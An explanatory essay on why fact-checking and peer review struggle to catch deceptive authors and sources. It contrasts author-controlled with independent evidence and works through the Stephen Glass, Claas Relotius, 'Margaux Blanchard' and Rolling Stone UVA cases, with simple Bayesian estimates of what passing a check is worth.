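# How verification fails when authors or sources deceive reviewers, and the limits of checking evidence that cannot be verified

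## What fact-checkers and peer reviewers check, and what they take on trust

Before a magazine publishes a story, a fact-checker goes through its statements one at a time. At a scientific journal, peer reviewers who are experts in the subject judge a manuscript and advise the editor whether to publish it. Both procedures catch many mistakes, but they share a weakness because most of the material they examine comes from the person being checked.

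Author-controlled evidence reaches the checker only through the author: interview notes, a dataset, a source's phone number. Independent evidence arrives by a route that the author does not control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* has a homely example of the difference. Mary says that Joan is in Arkansas, and a listener believes it purely on Mary's word. Then a postcard arrives from Joan in Arkansas, and the belief hardly depends on Mary any more. (If Mary had delivered the postcard by hand, the listener would be more or less back at the start.)

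### A magazine fact-check

Rolzhausen (2023) describes in *Word by Word, Line by Line* how she checked a short section of "What ISIS Really Wants", Graeme Wood's 2015 feature for The Atlantic on the ideology of the Islamic State.

She started with Wood himself. At The Atlantic, the author either footnotes the piece with sources or walks the checker through it, and the checker asks what the author is most worried about. The author controls all of this. Other publications begin the same way. Maisonneuve (2017), a Canadian magazine, asks its writers for an annotated copy, contact details for the main sources and any documents that are hard to get. OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters, asks in its guide *Fact Checking* for a footnote on every sentence that makes a claim, and the guide's model footnote cites four press releases, an interview, a web search and a video. A checker can open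 some of those without the reporter's help, so part of that evidence is independent, although the reporter still chose the sources.

The checker then underlines in red pencil every fact that needs checking and marks the legally risky passages for triple-checking. The author provides no evidence at this stage and has little influence over what the checker chooses to test.

Next the checker compares the underlined claims with the reporter's material. Cross (2025), in *How to work with fact checkers*, tells writers to expect requests for interview recordings and transcripts. A recording is harder to fake than typed notes, but the reporter supplies both, so the author controls the evidence at this step too.

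The checker then phones the sources. One of Wood's main sources was Musa Cerantonio, a young Australian known for guiding foreigners to join the Islamic State. Wood's draft attributed a claim about the group's leaders to Cerantonio's friends. Cerantonio told Rolzhausen by phone that it came from someone he talked to in chat rooms, not really a friend. Wood realised who he meant, and they rewrote the line to describe a Western convert inside the group.

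Calling the source is probably the most valuable step, and it's hard to classify as either checking or trust. The person who answers can contradict the author, as Cerantonio did. But the checker usually gets the number from the author, and it may belong to an accomplice. The call becomes properly independent when the checker finds the person some other way, such as through an employer's switchboard.

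A writer at The American Prospect explains that most magazines check quotes against the writer's notes instead of calling the people quoted, because people who hear their words read back tend to disown the revealing parts. The writer thinks it matters more to check that the subjects exist, since a real person who notices a misquotation will complain. Stephen Glass, a New Republic reporter, forged his notes and invented people who could not complain.

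Rolzhausen also took the passage to the British preacher and ISIS supporter Anjem Choudary and the Princeton scholar Cole Bunzel. Both thought that one line overstated the religious penalty for leaders who failed to establish a caliphate. Cerantonio, who had originally made the claim to Wood, softened his position when she asked him directly. Choudary and Bunzel judged the line independently of Cerantonio, but Wood had already quoted both men elsewhere in the piece, so even the outside opinions came from people he had chosen. Powell's *Is That a Fact?*, an extract from a handbook for checkers, suggests that a checker confirming the details of a Beverly Hills party, such as whether it had a pink tent and two orchestras, might call the hosts or another guest. If the reporter never mentioned that guest, the checker has found about as independent a source as magazine checking allows.

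Press clippings are also independent of the author, but that doesn't make them reliable. In *Reckless Falsehoods*, Lamey recalls a complaint by Michael Kinsley, a former editor of The New Republic, that magazine checkers accept a fact if the New York Times or another newspaper has printed it, even though those newspapers employ no checkers of their own.

The last step is a conversation with the author about fixes, which the author again controls. This is the thorough version of fact-checking. GIJN, a network of investigative newsrooms, reports that it is now far more common for reporters to check their own stories, and the legal department has the last word.

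### Peer review at a journal

A journal's procedure has fewer steps. The author sends in a manuscript, and an editor decides whether it is worth reviewing and, if so, looks for reviewers, commonly two to five. In *Scientists can't even prove their data are real*, an editor recounts handling a paper on geckos that seemed to play in running wheels. The editor emailed several experts on animal play, two agreed to review the paper, and the author responded to their comments. That exchange took place on an open web page, which is unusual, but conventional journals follow much the same sequence.

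The author controls everything in the manuscript and the reply to the reviewers. The reviewers' only independent resources are their knowledge of the field and the published literature. They can use these to run a plausibility check, which tests whether the claims are consistent with each other and with other people's findings. They can't use it to establish whether the experiment was actually done. Reviewers do not usually phone the technician or the patients, as a magazine fact-checker would.

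Peer reviewers mostly do not see the raw data. According to Public Health Post's *Trust and Verify*, they trust that the data are legitimate and that the study was run as described. Koullouros and Maddern (2022), in *Surgical publications*, point out that a reviewer would have to examine the raw records and redo the statistics to conclude that data were fabricated. Some reputable journals now do this, but it takes a lot of labour. Otherwise, journals rely on co-authors to vouch for the data, and on the ethics committees and funders who approved the project. But co-authors are not independent of the author, and the committees normally give their approval before the data exist.

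An observant reviewer can sometimes detect fabricated data from the manuscript alone. The usual signs, according to Koullouros and Maddern, are too many numbers ending in 0 or 5, digits that occur in the wrong proportions (low digits are more common in many real datasets), and results that look too good. Reviewers can catch careless fabricators this way, but careful ones can learn the same signs and avoid them.

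A researcher's colleagues tend to have better evidence of deception than a journal's reviewers do. Koullouros and Maddern recount the case of Banerjee, a junior doctor at an English teaching hospital who had 49 publications in his first 18 months. The laboratory staff grew suspicious because he described experiments on equipment he had no training to use, with supplies in quantities the lab had never bought. A journal's reviewers would not have seen the purchase orders. The staff refused to be named as authors on his papers, but their supervisor repeatedly dismissed their concerns.

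Defenders of peer review, such as Rolin in *Trust in Science*, say that it was never meant to audit every stage of the work. Rolin describes its purpose as making sure that research is, among other things, significant, original, well argued and clearly presented. After the Surgisphere affair in 2020, which involved hospital data that reviewers had not seen, people argued publicly about whether that is good enough.

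### Three ways for a piece to be false

A false statement can get into print because the author made a mistake, the author lied, or someone lied to the author. These are very different problems for a checker, even though the false sentence reads the same in each case.

Cross writes that she had grown used to fact-checkers saving her from embarrassment by catching a typo, a transposed number or a misspelled name. Such mistakes make two records disagree, as when the notebook has 47 and the draft has 74, so anyone who patiently compares the two will find them. This works even when both documents come from the author, because the author wasn't trying to make them match.

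A lying author who invents both a story and the notes behind it tries to make them match, so a fact-checker who compares the two finds no discrepancies. Comparing every line doesn't help much, because it makes the checker more confident without showing whether the story is true.

A fact-checker's phone call to a source might expose a lying author, but it can fail when the source has lied to an honest author. The author's notes and recording are real, and the source repeats the same story on the phone. The checker then needs evidence independent of both the source and the author. Scientists face the same problem when the source is a colleague. Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, quotes a senior researcher who had been showing around a postdoctoral fellow's groundbreaking data and then found that he had been making it up. She had stopped reviewing his original data once the exciting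 results came in.

The working relationship between checkers and writers also makes the first kind of failure more likely. *How fact checking and reporting mix*, in the Columbia Journalism Review, describes checking at The New Yorker as putting the accuracy of the piece first and backing up the writer second. Rolzhausen compares checkers to guardian angels on the author's shoulder. This is a sensible way to treat the honest majority of writers, but checkers who work this way are not looking for forged notes.

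Peer review is not especially good at catching even honest errors. Schachtman Law (2011), a lawyer's blog, cites surveys from 1977 to 1991 that found statistical errors in 30% to 90% of medical papers. The surveys are old, and the range is so wide that they almost certainly counted different things, but such errors are often visible in the manuscript itself. Schachtman Law also quotes the physicist David Goodstein, who wrote in a reference manual for American courts that peer review "works very poorly in catching cheating or fraud".

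FitzGerald, in *Segregate Assessment of Data Validity from the More Complex Issue of Fraud*, argues that it is easier to establish whether data are valid than whether anyone committed fraud, and that institutions should keep the two inquiries apart. This separation would help checkers, because they can check whether the records exist and support the claim in the same way whether the source lied, was deceived or made a mistake.

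### Hardwig on relying on what one cannot check

Some of this trust is unavoidable. The philosopher John Hardwig makes the best-known argument for this in *Epistemic Dependence* (1985). He imagines that person A has evidence for a claim, while person B has none but has good reasons to think that A has done the necessary inquiry. Hardwig holds that B then has good reasons to believe the claim, even if B could never do the inquiry and wouldn't understand A's evidence.

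On Hardwig's view, B's reasons are evidence that A knows what A is talking about, not evidence for the claim itself. The case for the claim gets no stronger when B hears about A's evidence, and a chain of people vouching for one another has to end with someone who has that evidence. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this part of the view but accepts that people depend on experts. Hardwig thinks refusing to rely on anyone would not solve the problem, because a person who insisted on checking everything would end up with a small number of crude and untested beliefs.

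Experts, like everyone else, take results on trust. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors. Making the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. Five groups then examined more than two million pictures and measured 300,000 interesting events to find 47 of the kind they wanted. No one person could have done all this, and many of the authors would not know how a given number in the paper was produced. Hardwig observes that scientists repeat each other's experiments only when the result is important and something seems suspicious. He thinks they are horrified when a fraud comes to light because it makes them face how much of their own work rests on results they never verified and couldn't have.

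Hardwig says at one point in the paper that bad faith among peers is less of a worry than bad faith in an expert who advises a layman, because peers can test each other's arguments and will expose a cheat. A few pages later, he shows peers taking each other's results on trust. Both points seem right, because a reviewer is the author's equal in judging a manuscript's reasoning but is close to a layman about what happened in the author's lab.

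Hardwig returned to the subject in 1991. As Rolin sets out his argument, if B has to depend on A, then B's belief is only as reliable as A's character, meaning whether A is honest, competent, conscientious and able to judge the limits of their own knowledge. Hardwig considers relying on incentives instead, on the view that even a selfish scientist will behave if science catches its cheats and punishes them severely. He grants that better institutions help but denies that they can replace character, since "there are no 'people-proof' institutions". Rolin adds an objection from the philosopher Karen Frost-Arnold, that the incentive argument assumes someone always detects cheating and always punishes it effectively. The threat of punishment deters cheating only to the extent that cheating is detected, which is in doubt.

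Machery replies to Hardwig that scientists don't need to trust each other. He defines trusting a colleague as assuming that they have good reasons for what they report, and relying on a colleague as assuming only that they are able to have good reasons and are trying to. A baseball manager relies on his best hitters without trusting them to hit, since even Ty Cobb, who holds the record career average, got a hit in only 36.6% of his at-bats. A lost hiker follows an unsure stranger's directions, then asks again on meeting someone else. A scientist can likewise build on other people's results while suspending judgement about whether they are right.

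This account explains well how to live with honest error, but it helps less with deception, because reliance still assumes that the other person is trying to report on the basis of good reasons, and a fabricator isn't. Machery requires genuine indicators of a colleague's competence and intentions, but an editor with a manuscript from a stranger has few of those. The hiker's second question is useful because asking somebody else can provide independent evidence, whether the first informant was confused or lying.

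### What passing a check is worth

How much should a reader's suspicion drop when a piece has passed its check? Suppose that a share p of submissions is deceptive, that the check catches a share d of those (its detection rate), and that honest work always passes. By Bayes' rule, the share of deceptive work among the pieces that pass is

p(1 − d) / (p(1 − d) + 1 − p)

The risk that a piece is deceptive after passing a check is the number of deceptive pieces that pass divided by the total number that pass. The inputs here are all illustrative. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 submissions are deceptive (p = 2%) and that all 9,800 honest ones pass. A check that detects 90% of deceptive pieces lets 20 through, which is 0.2% of the 9,820 that pass. A check that detects 5% lets 190 through, which is 1.9% of the 9,990 that pass. A reader who put the risk at 2% beforehand should lower it only to 1.9% when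 a piece passes the second check.

The same check can catch transposed numbers and forged notebooks at very different rates. An editor gets constant feedback about how well it catches transposed numbers, because the editor sees the many corrections, but very little about how well it catches forged notebooks.

The true value of p is unknown. Koullouros and Maddern cite a meta-analysis of surveys in which up to 4.9% of scientists admitted to fabricating data. But that is a share of scientists, each of whom might have faked anything from a single table in a long career to all of their data. It also includes only those willing to admit it.

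Adding reviewers helps less than it would if their chances of spotting a deception were independent, because they all read the same manuscript. Five reviewers with independent 5% chances would together catch about 23% of deceptions, and the share of deceptive manuscripts among those that passed would fall to about 1.6%. But if the evidence of deception is in a purchase ledger that reviewers don't see, all five will miss it.

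The formula also rests on the optimistic assumption that honest work always passes. Suppose the strong check, which catches 90% of deceptive submissions, also flags 5% of honest ones. It then flags 180 deceptive submissions and 490 honest ones, so nearly three quarters of the suspected authors are honest.

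## A reporter who forged his notes: Stephen Glass at The New Republic

Stephen Glass joined The New Republic, a political weekly in Washington, in 1995. From June 1996 until May 1998, when the magazine fired him at the age of 25, he published dozens of articles that he had partly or entirely invented. He had an advantage over the people who checked his stories because he had run the magazine's fact-checking department, according to *Hello, My Name Is Stephen Glass, and I'm Sorry* (Rosin, 2014). Rosin, a colleague and close friend, suspected nothing.

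He started small. His first fabrication, according to the Supreme Court of California's *In re Glass* (2014), was a quotation from an unnamed source who compared a congressman to a school hall monitor. (The court had to go through all this because Glass later applied to become a lawyer. It turned him down.)

### How "Hack Heaven" passed its checks

Glass made up everything in "Hack Heaven", an article in the issue dated 18 May 1998. It was about a 15-year-old called Ian Restil who broke into the computers of a Californian software firm, Jukt Micronics, and posted its employees' salaries on its website. The article said the firm then hired him, and an agent handled the deal. It also described a hackers' conference in Bethesda, Maryland, radio advertisements in which Nevada officials begged companies not to deal with hackers, and a law that 21 states were considering.

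Jason Zengerle, a young staffer, fact-checked the article. About 25 years later he told Poynter, a journalism institute, that he wished he had pressed Glass instead of taking his word. The magazine assumed that a writer who had notes had done the reporting, and Glass was good at forging notes. CBS News' *Stephen Glass* describes diagrams he drew of made-up meetings between people who didn't exist.

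Joseph Landau, another checker at the magazine, testified that Glass had a better reputation for accuracy than other writers because his notes were thorough and he seemed forthcoming. But Landau said Glass tended to leave the checking to the last minute, so checkers had to rush and couldn't do it face to face. When Glass couldn't back up a fact, he promised to phone the source himself and soon came back with a confirmation and some updated material. Landau found this reassuring, even though Glass was making the calls meant to check his own work.

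According to CBS News' *Writer Fabricated 27 of 41 Stories*, the magazine's editor, Charles Lane, said Glass also told the checkers that some of his sources were so deep and dark that they had asked not to be called back.

Zengerle says the checks also failed because the magazine was tiny. He had 10 or 15 colleagues, and catching Glass would have meant accusing one of them of fraud. A checker can point out a wrong date without offending anyone, but can't politely ask a friend whether his source exists.

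The people Glass invented could not complain about his articles, but some real people did, without success. When a representative of the actor Alec Baldwin disputed an article about a campaign bus tour, Glass rejected the complaint in print, and the dispute seemed to end in his favour. Lane's predecessor, Michael Kelly, wrote a vicious letter to another person who had challenged Glass's facts, accusing them of lying and demanding an apology. These complaints gave the magazine unsolicited, independent evidence about Glass, but its editors treated them as attacks on a colleague.

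Most of the forgeries that made Glass famous came after publication. He needed them once a Forbes reporter asked Lane about "Hack Heaven" and Lane began questioning him. According to the Supreme Court of California, Glass spent a night at home producing interview notes, business cards, a voicemail box, a website and newsletters. It is therefore uncertain how many documents Zengerle saw. The website, at least, can't have been part of the original check, since it carried a letter complaining about how The New Republic had portrayed the company.

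Lane's checks were much tougher than the first round, and Glass tried to meet each one with a new forgery. Lane asked for contact details for everyone in the article, and Glass supplied phone numbers and email addresses. When Lane called the numbers, he reached voicemail greetings, some in voices that seemed altered. The number for Jukt Micronics was for a mobile phone owned by Glass's brother, who also posed as a source. Lane emailed the teenage hacker and got strange replies. As evidence that the "National Assembly of Hackers" existed, Glass had a voicemail box for it and a copy of its newsletter, *Computer Insider*.

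The website was meant to show that Jukt Micronics existed, but Lane didn't believe it. Glass had put it on America Online's member pages, which a Silicon Valley company would not have used.

Lane then made Glass take him to the conference venue. Glass picked a building in Bethesda that he had never been inside. The space was obviously unsuitable for a conference, so he made up an explanation about tables around the perimeter. Someone who worked in the building told them that no such event had taken place. Unlike a newsletter, which Glass could forge overnight, the building and the people who worked there were largely outside his control.

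### What Forbes searched

Adam Penenberg covered technology for Forbes Digital Tool, the website of the business magazine Forbes. In *Shattered Glass at The New Republic* (Robertson, 1998), he said he had assumed that Glass's article was true and that he had missed the story. But he knew that hackers who get caught are normally in a lot of trouble, and none of the hackers he trusted had heard of the events in the article.

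He and his colleagues then went through the article claim by claim. The table follows Penenberg's account of the search, *lies, damned lies, and fiction* (1998).

| Claim in "Hack Heaven" | Where Forbes looked | What it found |
|---|---|---|
| Jukt Micronics, a big software firm in California | Search engines, the Lexis-Nexis news database, a software trade association, the state tax board, the secretary of state, phone listings in all 15 area codes | No company website, taxes, registration or listing. Lexis-Nexis had one reference, which was Glass's article |
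| Radio advertisements in Nevada | Las Vegas police, the highway patrol, the attorney general's office, four large radio stations, two newspapers | Nobody knew of them |
| Two computer-crime organisations | The Justice Department, the FBI, the Customs Department, police in California and New Hampshire | Nobody had heard of either |
| The National Assembly of Hackers and its conference | Hackers | Nobody had heard of it or gone to the conference |
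| The "Uniform Computer Security Act" | Law enforcement officials and the national body for uniform state laws | Nobody knew of it |

Penenberg rightly complains that it is hard to prove a negative, but some failed searches are much stronger evidence than others. A secretive teenager could easily exist without appearing in any database, but a large software firm could not operate in California without ever paying tax. The useful searches were of records that a real company would have had to appear in and that Glass could not edit, such as the tax board's. A website was weaker evidence that Jukt Micronics existed, because Glass could build one in an evening.

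The investigation took from Tuesday, when Penenberg read the article, to Sunday, when Forbes published. Several colleagues helped, and the webmaster saved a copy of the Jukt site in case Glass deleted it. No weekly magazine could investigate every article this thoroughly. But Forbes was trying to prove in public that a respected competitor had printed a hoax. A fact-checker has the much easier job of noticing that the author can't show the company exists. One call to the secretary of state would probably have been enough to hold the article back.

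Forbes put its findings to Lane on Friday 8 May. On Saturday, Lane confronted Glass with evidence that his brother had posed as a source. Glass confessed that he had invented the article, and Lane fired him. Lane told Forbes, "Your inquiries triggered my inquiry" (Penenberg, 1998, *Forbes smokes out fake New Republic story on hackers*).

### Counting the fabrications and telling readers

The staff then spent several weeks re-reporting everything Glass had written for the magazine. In each article, they underlined confirmed phrases in blue, false ones in red, and those they could not settle in plain pencil. The magazine also hired a private investigator and ran up legal fees in the tens of thousands of dollars.

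The New Republic concluded that at least 27 of the 41 articles contained fabrication, including six that were entirely or almost entirely made up. It admitted to three invented articles and part of a fourth in one issue, then listed another 23 in the issue of 29 June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Magazine Apologizes for Fabricated Articles*. In their note, the editors apologised and offered "no excuses". Commonweal quotes them as writing that the magazine's strictness towards others could not be credible unless they applied it to themselves. They also took the fabricated articles off the magazine's website and posted an apology, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *through a glass darkly*.

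Lane was wrong when he said in June 1998 that the magazine knew everything important. He had sent Glass's lawyer a summary of the passages he found suspicious so that Glass could confirm which were false. Glass denied any fabrication in four articles that Lane had rightly suspected. Four more contained inventions that Lane had not suspected, and he learned about them only from Glass's application to the California bar, about a decade later. Glass said he had been too distressed to notice the gaps. He eventually testified that all but a handful of his articles, of which the court counts 42, contained fabrications. Poynter puts the number of articles with fabrications at 36 or more.

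So the magazine's correction was incomplete for much the same reason as its fact-checking. It did a lot of independent work, but it had to ask Glass about whatever it couldn't check itself. Harper's, a monthly that had published a Glass article in February 1998, had even less information. It asked his lawyers that year which parts were true and got no response, according to the ABA Journal. About 17 years later, Glass sent Harper's a letter that went through the article paragraph by paragraph. iMediaEthics' *Harper's Issues its First Retraction* reports that at least 5,647 of the 7,902 words (71%) were based on fabrication. Harper's retracted the whole article but left it available with a notice attached, which is more useful than removing it for anyone studying how he did it.

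### Would stricter checking have caught him?

Plenty of people thought so at the time. Peter Canby, who ran the checking department at The New Yorker, said his people "would have smoked it out very quickly". Penenberg said a phrase like "big-time software firm" would never have got through at Forbes Digital Tool, because an editor would have asked which city the company was in and whether it was public or private. Lane disagreed. He told Robertson, "Fact-checking is not a defense against a systematic deception of this kind."

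The critics are clearly right about "Hack Heaven." The article named many companies, agencies and laws, and any checker who looked for them outside Glass's notes would have found nothing. Lane recognized the forgeries within days once he started looking.

The Harper's article was much harder to check. It was an account of Glass's time working for a telephone psychic service. Edemariam was in charge of fact-checking at Harper's, and a colleague had checked the piece. In *Victim of a masterclass in how to lie*, Edemariam calls it about the ideal uncheckable article. Glass had stubs showing that he worked for the Psychic Believers Network, and anyone could watch the company's television advertisements. The rest of the piece consisted of private phone calls with anonymous strangers. Glass had no tapes of the calls, which might have been a warning sign, but he had a respectable excuse because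 many American states forbid recording a call without telling the other person.

A stricter checker could have called the psychic service and asked about the managers Glass quoted. This might have exposed some of the invented conversations, but the company would have denied such an unflattering account by an employee even if it were true. The checker could not have reached the callers. The only firm safeguard would have been to refuse to print scenes that rested on Glass's word alone, which would also have excluded a lot of honest first-person reporting.

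Stricter checking is therefore likely to catch Glass's articles about invented companies but unlikely to catch those about anonymous people. Glass told CBS News that he knew how the system worked and made sure his stories could get through it. If The New Republic had looked up every company, he would probably have stopped inventing companies and written more of the stories he was already writing about anonymous people in hotel rooms. That might still have been an improvement, because it's harder to fill a magazine with sensational stories when none of them can name an institution.

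Checking the notes more carefully would have achieved little, since Glass had written them to match his articles. Notes are useful to a checker mainly as a list of people and places to look up independently.

### Claas Relotius at Der Spiegel

Der Spiegel, the German news weekly, had a department meant to prevent this kind of fabrication. Its dozens of checkers went through articles line by line before publication, but Claas Relotius got invented stories past them for years. By the time the magazine exposed him in December 2018, he had written around 60 articles for it and won several journalism prizes.

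The department was good at comparing names, dates, places and figures with archives and published sources. It did not normally phone the people a reporter had quoted, and it mostly took the reporter's word for what he had seen and heard. Relotius's inventions were mostly quotes and first-hand observations of this kind. He also tended to write about people far from Germany, who were unlikely to read his articles.

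A phone call would have exposed some of the false claims made by Claas Relotius, a reporter at *Der Spiegel*. In a 2017 article about Fergus Falls, a small town in Minnesota, he wrote that the cinema was still showing *American Sniper* about two years after the film came out. Two residents, Michele Anderson and Jake Krohn, later included this claim in a long list they published of the article's falsehoods.

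Juan Moreno, a freelance reporter for Der Spiegel, found Relotius out. The magazine had paired the two men on an article about the border between Mexico and the United States, published in November 2018. Moreno travelled with migrants in Mexico, while Relotius was supposedly with an armed civilian group in Arizona. Moreno doubted his colleague's half of the story and told the editors, who at first believed Relotius. So Moreno used a trip to the United States for another assignment to find two of the men in the article. They told him they had never met Relotius.

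Der Spiegel's commission of inquiry reported in May 2019. It found no sign that anyone else at the magazine had known about the fabrications, but it criticised the checking and the slow response to Moreno's warnings. Moreno had questioned the people in the story, as New Yorker checkers routinely do, but he was a freelancer challenging a star reporter and had to risk his own job to do it.

### The "Margaux Blanchard" articles

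Glass and Relotius were real people, and their editors could call them in and question them. In August 2025 the trade publication Press Gazette reported that at least six outlets had taken down articles by a freelance writer called Margaux Blanchard. She was apparently invented, and a language model apparently wrote her articles. The evidence that a model wrote them is circumstantial, and rests largely on people and places in the articles that nobody could trace.

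Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine called Dispatch, had raised the alarm. Blanchard had pitched him a story about Gravemont, a former mining town in Colorado that had supposedly become a training ground for death investigators. Furedi looked for the town and couldn't find it. The search for Jukt Micronics had also found nothing, but such a search now takes only a few minutes.

Wired, the technology magazine, published a Blanchard article in May 2025 about couples who hold their weddings inside the video game Minecraft. Wired later admitted that the article had not gone through a proper fact-check or received a second edit from a senior editor. A fact-check would most likely have caught the problem, because a checker would have tried to reach the people quoted. Wired's editors became suspicious when the writer would not supply the details that the payment system required and asked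 to be paid in other ways. They ran the text through two AI-detection tools, and both judged that a human had probably written it, which was wrong if the suspicion that a language model wrote it is right.

Business Insider had a different problem. It had published two personal essays under Blanchard's name, one about working from home as a parent and the other about having a first child at 45. It removed both and said that they did not meet its standards. Everything in such an essay comes from the author's own life, so an editor has no sources to call and no company to look up. The editor can readily check only whether the author is a real person with that life, through a video call, an identity document or a few questions to someone who knows her. Business Insider said afterwards that it had tightened its verification of contributors. This should stop another contributor like Margaux Blanchard,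 but it would not have stopped Stephen Glass, who worked in the same office as his editors.

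## A source who misled the reporter: Rolling Stone's "A Rape on Campus"

On 19 November 2014 Rolling Stone, an American music magazine that also runs long investigations, published "A Rape on Campus" by Sabrina Rubin Erdely. The article opened with the account of a University of Virginia (UVA) student it called Jackie, who said that seven men had raped her at the Phi Kappa Psi fraternity house in September 2012. Sixteen days later, the magazine told readers that it no longer trusted her account.

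Unlike Stephen Glass, who deceived his editors, Erdely seems to have believed what she wrote. Rolling Stone asked Columbia University's journalism school to investigate. According to *How Columbia Journalism School conducted this investigation*, in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR), the magazine gave the reviewers Erdely's reporting records and drafts, paid them only expenses, and agreed to publish their report unedited after a legal review. *Rolling Stone and UVA* (Coronel, Coll and Kravitz, 2015), which CJR also published as *Rolling Stone's investigation*, concluded that the magazine could have avoided the failure. The three reviewers compared Erdely's transcripts of her recorded interviews with the audio, found them accurate, and found no evidence that she had invented anything. A checker who compared her draft with her notes would have learned only that she had accurately recorded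 what Jackie told her.

### How the article came to rest on one person

Erdely wanted a single case that would show what campus life was like for women. In July 2014 she phoned Emily Renda, a rape survivor who worked on sexual assault at UVA. Renda described a student who said she had been gang-raped at a fraternity, and added that the student's memory of it might not be perfect. Erdely replied that it was totally plausible. Renda put Erdely in touch with the student, Jackie, and Erdely interviewed her eight times.

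By the autumn, Jackie's account seemed to have plenty of support, but that support came from Jackie herself. Renda had mentioned the account in testimony to a Senate committee, and Rachel Soltis, who had shared a suite with Jackie in their first year, confirmed that Jackie had told her in January 2013 about a gang rape. Both knew only what Jackie had told them. Renda also advised Erdely against naming the fraternity, because two other women might still bring complaints against it. Everything that Renda, the university and Erdely knew about these women also came from Jackie.

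Soltis's confirmation showed that Jackie hadn't invented the story for Rolling Stone, because Jackie had told her a version of it 18 months before Erdely first called. But Soltis couldn't confirm what had happened four months before Jackie told her.

Erdely asked for physical and documentary evidence. Jackie supplied emails from a supervisor showing that she had worked at the university's pool, where she said she had met the man who took her to the party. Erdely asked to see the bloodstained dress, and Jackie eventually said her mother had thrown it away. Jackie also said her mother would talk to Erdely, but her mother did not respond to several messages.

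### The checks that Rolling Stone skipped

The easiest check was to talk to the three friends Jackie said she had called for help that night. In the article, one of them wants to take her to hospital, while the other two worry about what reporting a rape would do to her reputation and their social lives. Erdely had only their first names. She asked another student for help finding them, but the student wanted Jackie's permission first, and Erdely did not follow up. Coronel and colleagues think she could have found the friends through Facebook or by asking around. Instead, Erdely asked Jackie to approach one of them, Ryan. Jackie said he had angrily refused to take part because he was in a fraternity.

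Ryan Duffin later said this conversation never happened. He, Kathryn Hendley and Alex Stock all said they would have spoken to Erdely if she had contacted them. They would have denied saying what Jackie attributed to them, and told Erdely that Jackie had described her date that night as Haven Monahan, a student in her chemistry class, whereas she told Erdely he was a lifeguard. The police later failed to identify anyone called Haven Monahan.

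Erdely did contact the fraternity, but she asked its local president and national director only whether they could comment on allegations of gang rape, without giving them the date or Jackie's description of the man. She assumed that UVA had already told them the details, but the university had given them a different date and a much vaguer account. After the fraternity investigated following publication, its local president said that its bank records and social media showed no party on the night in question, and that none of its members had worked as a lifeguard at the pool. A checker would have needed to see the records, because the fraternity had an obvious interest in this finding, but that would still have been much better than having no records to ask for.

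The accused man was the hardest to find. Jackie refused to give his surname, saying he terrified her. When Erdely asked how else she could learn it, Jackie suggested asking the fraternity for its membership list. Jackie then stopped answering Erdely's messages for about two weeks. With the deadline close, Erdely consulted her editors and left Jackie a message offering to stop looking for the man and use the pseudonym "Drew", and Jackie quickly called back.

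Coronel and colleagues accept that tracing Drew would have taken time and luck, since Erdely would probably have had to persuade students to look through the pool's employment records. A lifeguard with the right first name had worked there at the same time as Jackie. He did not belong to Phi Kappa Psi, and the police found nothing linking him to an assault on her.

According to CJR, Erdely's editor, Sean Woods, told the Washington Post after publication that the magazine had verified that the accused men existed. Rolling Stone had not confirmed that even Drew existed.

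### What the fact-checker queried

Rolling Stone's fact-checker spent more than four hours on the phone with Jackie, going over every detail. Jackie corrected her on some points, and the checker came away with no doubts. UVA had heard a version of the story from Jackie and had reached no conclusion, but the checker thought the university believed it.

But the checker did notice that nobody had interviewed Ryan. The draft quoted his refusal as if he had given it to Rolling Stone. She wrote on the draft, "Put this on Jackie?" and asked whether anyone could confirm the quote with him. She says she pushed Woods and Erdely on this, and they decided they were comfortable not telling readers that nobody had contacted him. Woods also cut a line from an earlier draft disclosing that Jackie would not give the magazine Drew's full name.

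The checker did not take the matter to Coco McPherson, who ran the checking department. McPherson read the final draft and raised no concerns. She later said that editors "above my pay grade" had decided not to contact the friends. Will Dana, the managing editor, said he had trusted the fact-checking to resolve any remaining gaps. He didn't know that the checker had found one and Woods had overruled her.

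Woods and Erdely disagree about how the friends were left out. Woods says he repeatedly asked Erdely to reach them and she told him she couldn't. Erdely says he advised her to put the matter aside for the time being. The magazine's records do not show whose account is right.

### Two confirmations from one person

By phoning Jackie, the checker could have caught anything Erdely had misheard or embellished. But Jackie would probably have repeated any false claim of her own, whether she was lying or sincerely mistaken.

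Bayes' rule gives a rough idea of how little the second call adds. To update on a new piece of evidence, a checker multiplies the odds that a claim is true by

P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

Hearing Jackie repeat her account would give a checker almost no further reason to believe it. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that after hearing her say once that two of the friends argued against going to hospital, the checker is 80% confident in the claim, which is odds of 4 to 1. The checker then calls Jackie, who says the same thing again. Someone whose account is right might do that 99% of the time, and someone whose account is wrong 95% of the time. The call therefore multiplies the odds by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04, which raises the checker's confidence from 80% to 81%.

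Suppose the checker calls one of the friends instead. The friend might have an 80% chance of confirming the scene if it happened, since some people would deny having been so callous, and a 10% chance if it didn't. A confirmation would multiply the odds by 8 and raise the checker's confidence to 97%. A denial would multiply the odds by 0.2/0.9 and lower the checker's confidence to 47%, which is far too low to print the scene as fact.

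The three friends' denials would have counted for less than three independent ones, because the friends knew each other and two of them had the same motive for denying remarks that made them look bad. Ryan had less of a motive, because he was the one who wanted to take Jackie to hospital. The friends could also have given a checker the name Haven Monahan, which the checker could have looked up without trusting either them or Jackie.

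### How the account came apart

Richard Bradley, a former editor at the magazine George, questioned the article on his blog on 24 November. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, he had once fallen for Stephen Glass's faked articles, which made him warier.

Erdely's own doubts began a week after publication, when Jackie finally gave her the lifeguard's name but wasn't sure how to spell it. Erdely couldn't confirm that a man of that name had worked at the pool or belonged to the fraternity. After another conversation with Jackie in the early hours of 5 December, she told Woods she had lost confidence in Jackie's account.

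Meanwhile, T. Rees Shapiro of the Washington Post was talking to people Rolling Stone had missed. The Christian Science Monitor's *Rolling Stone backs off story of alleged fraternity rape at UVA* quotes the Post's first findings. Some of Jackie's close friends, who campaigned against sexual assault, believed something traumatic had happened to her but had come to doubt her account because details had changed over time.

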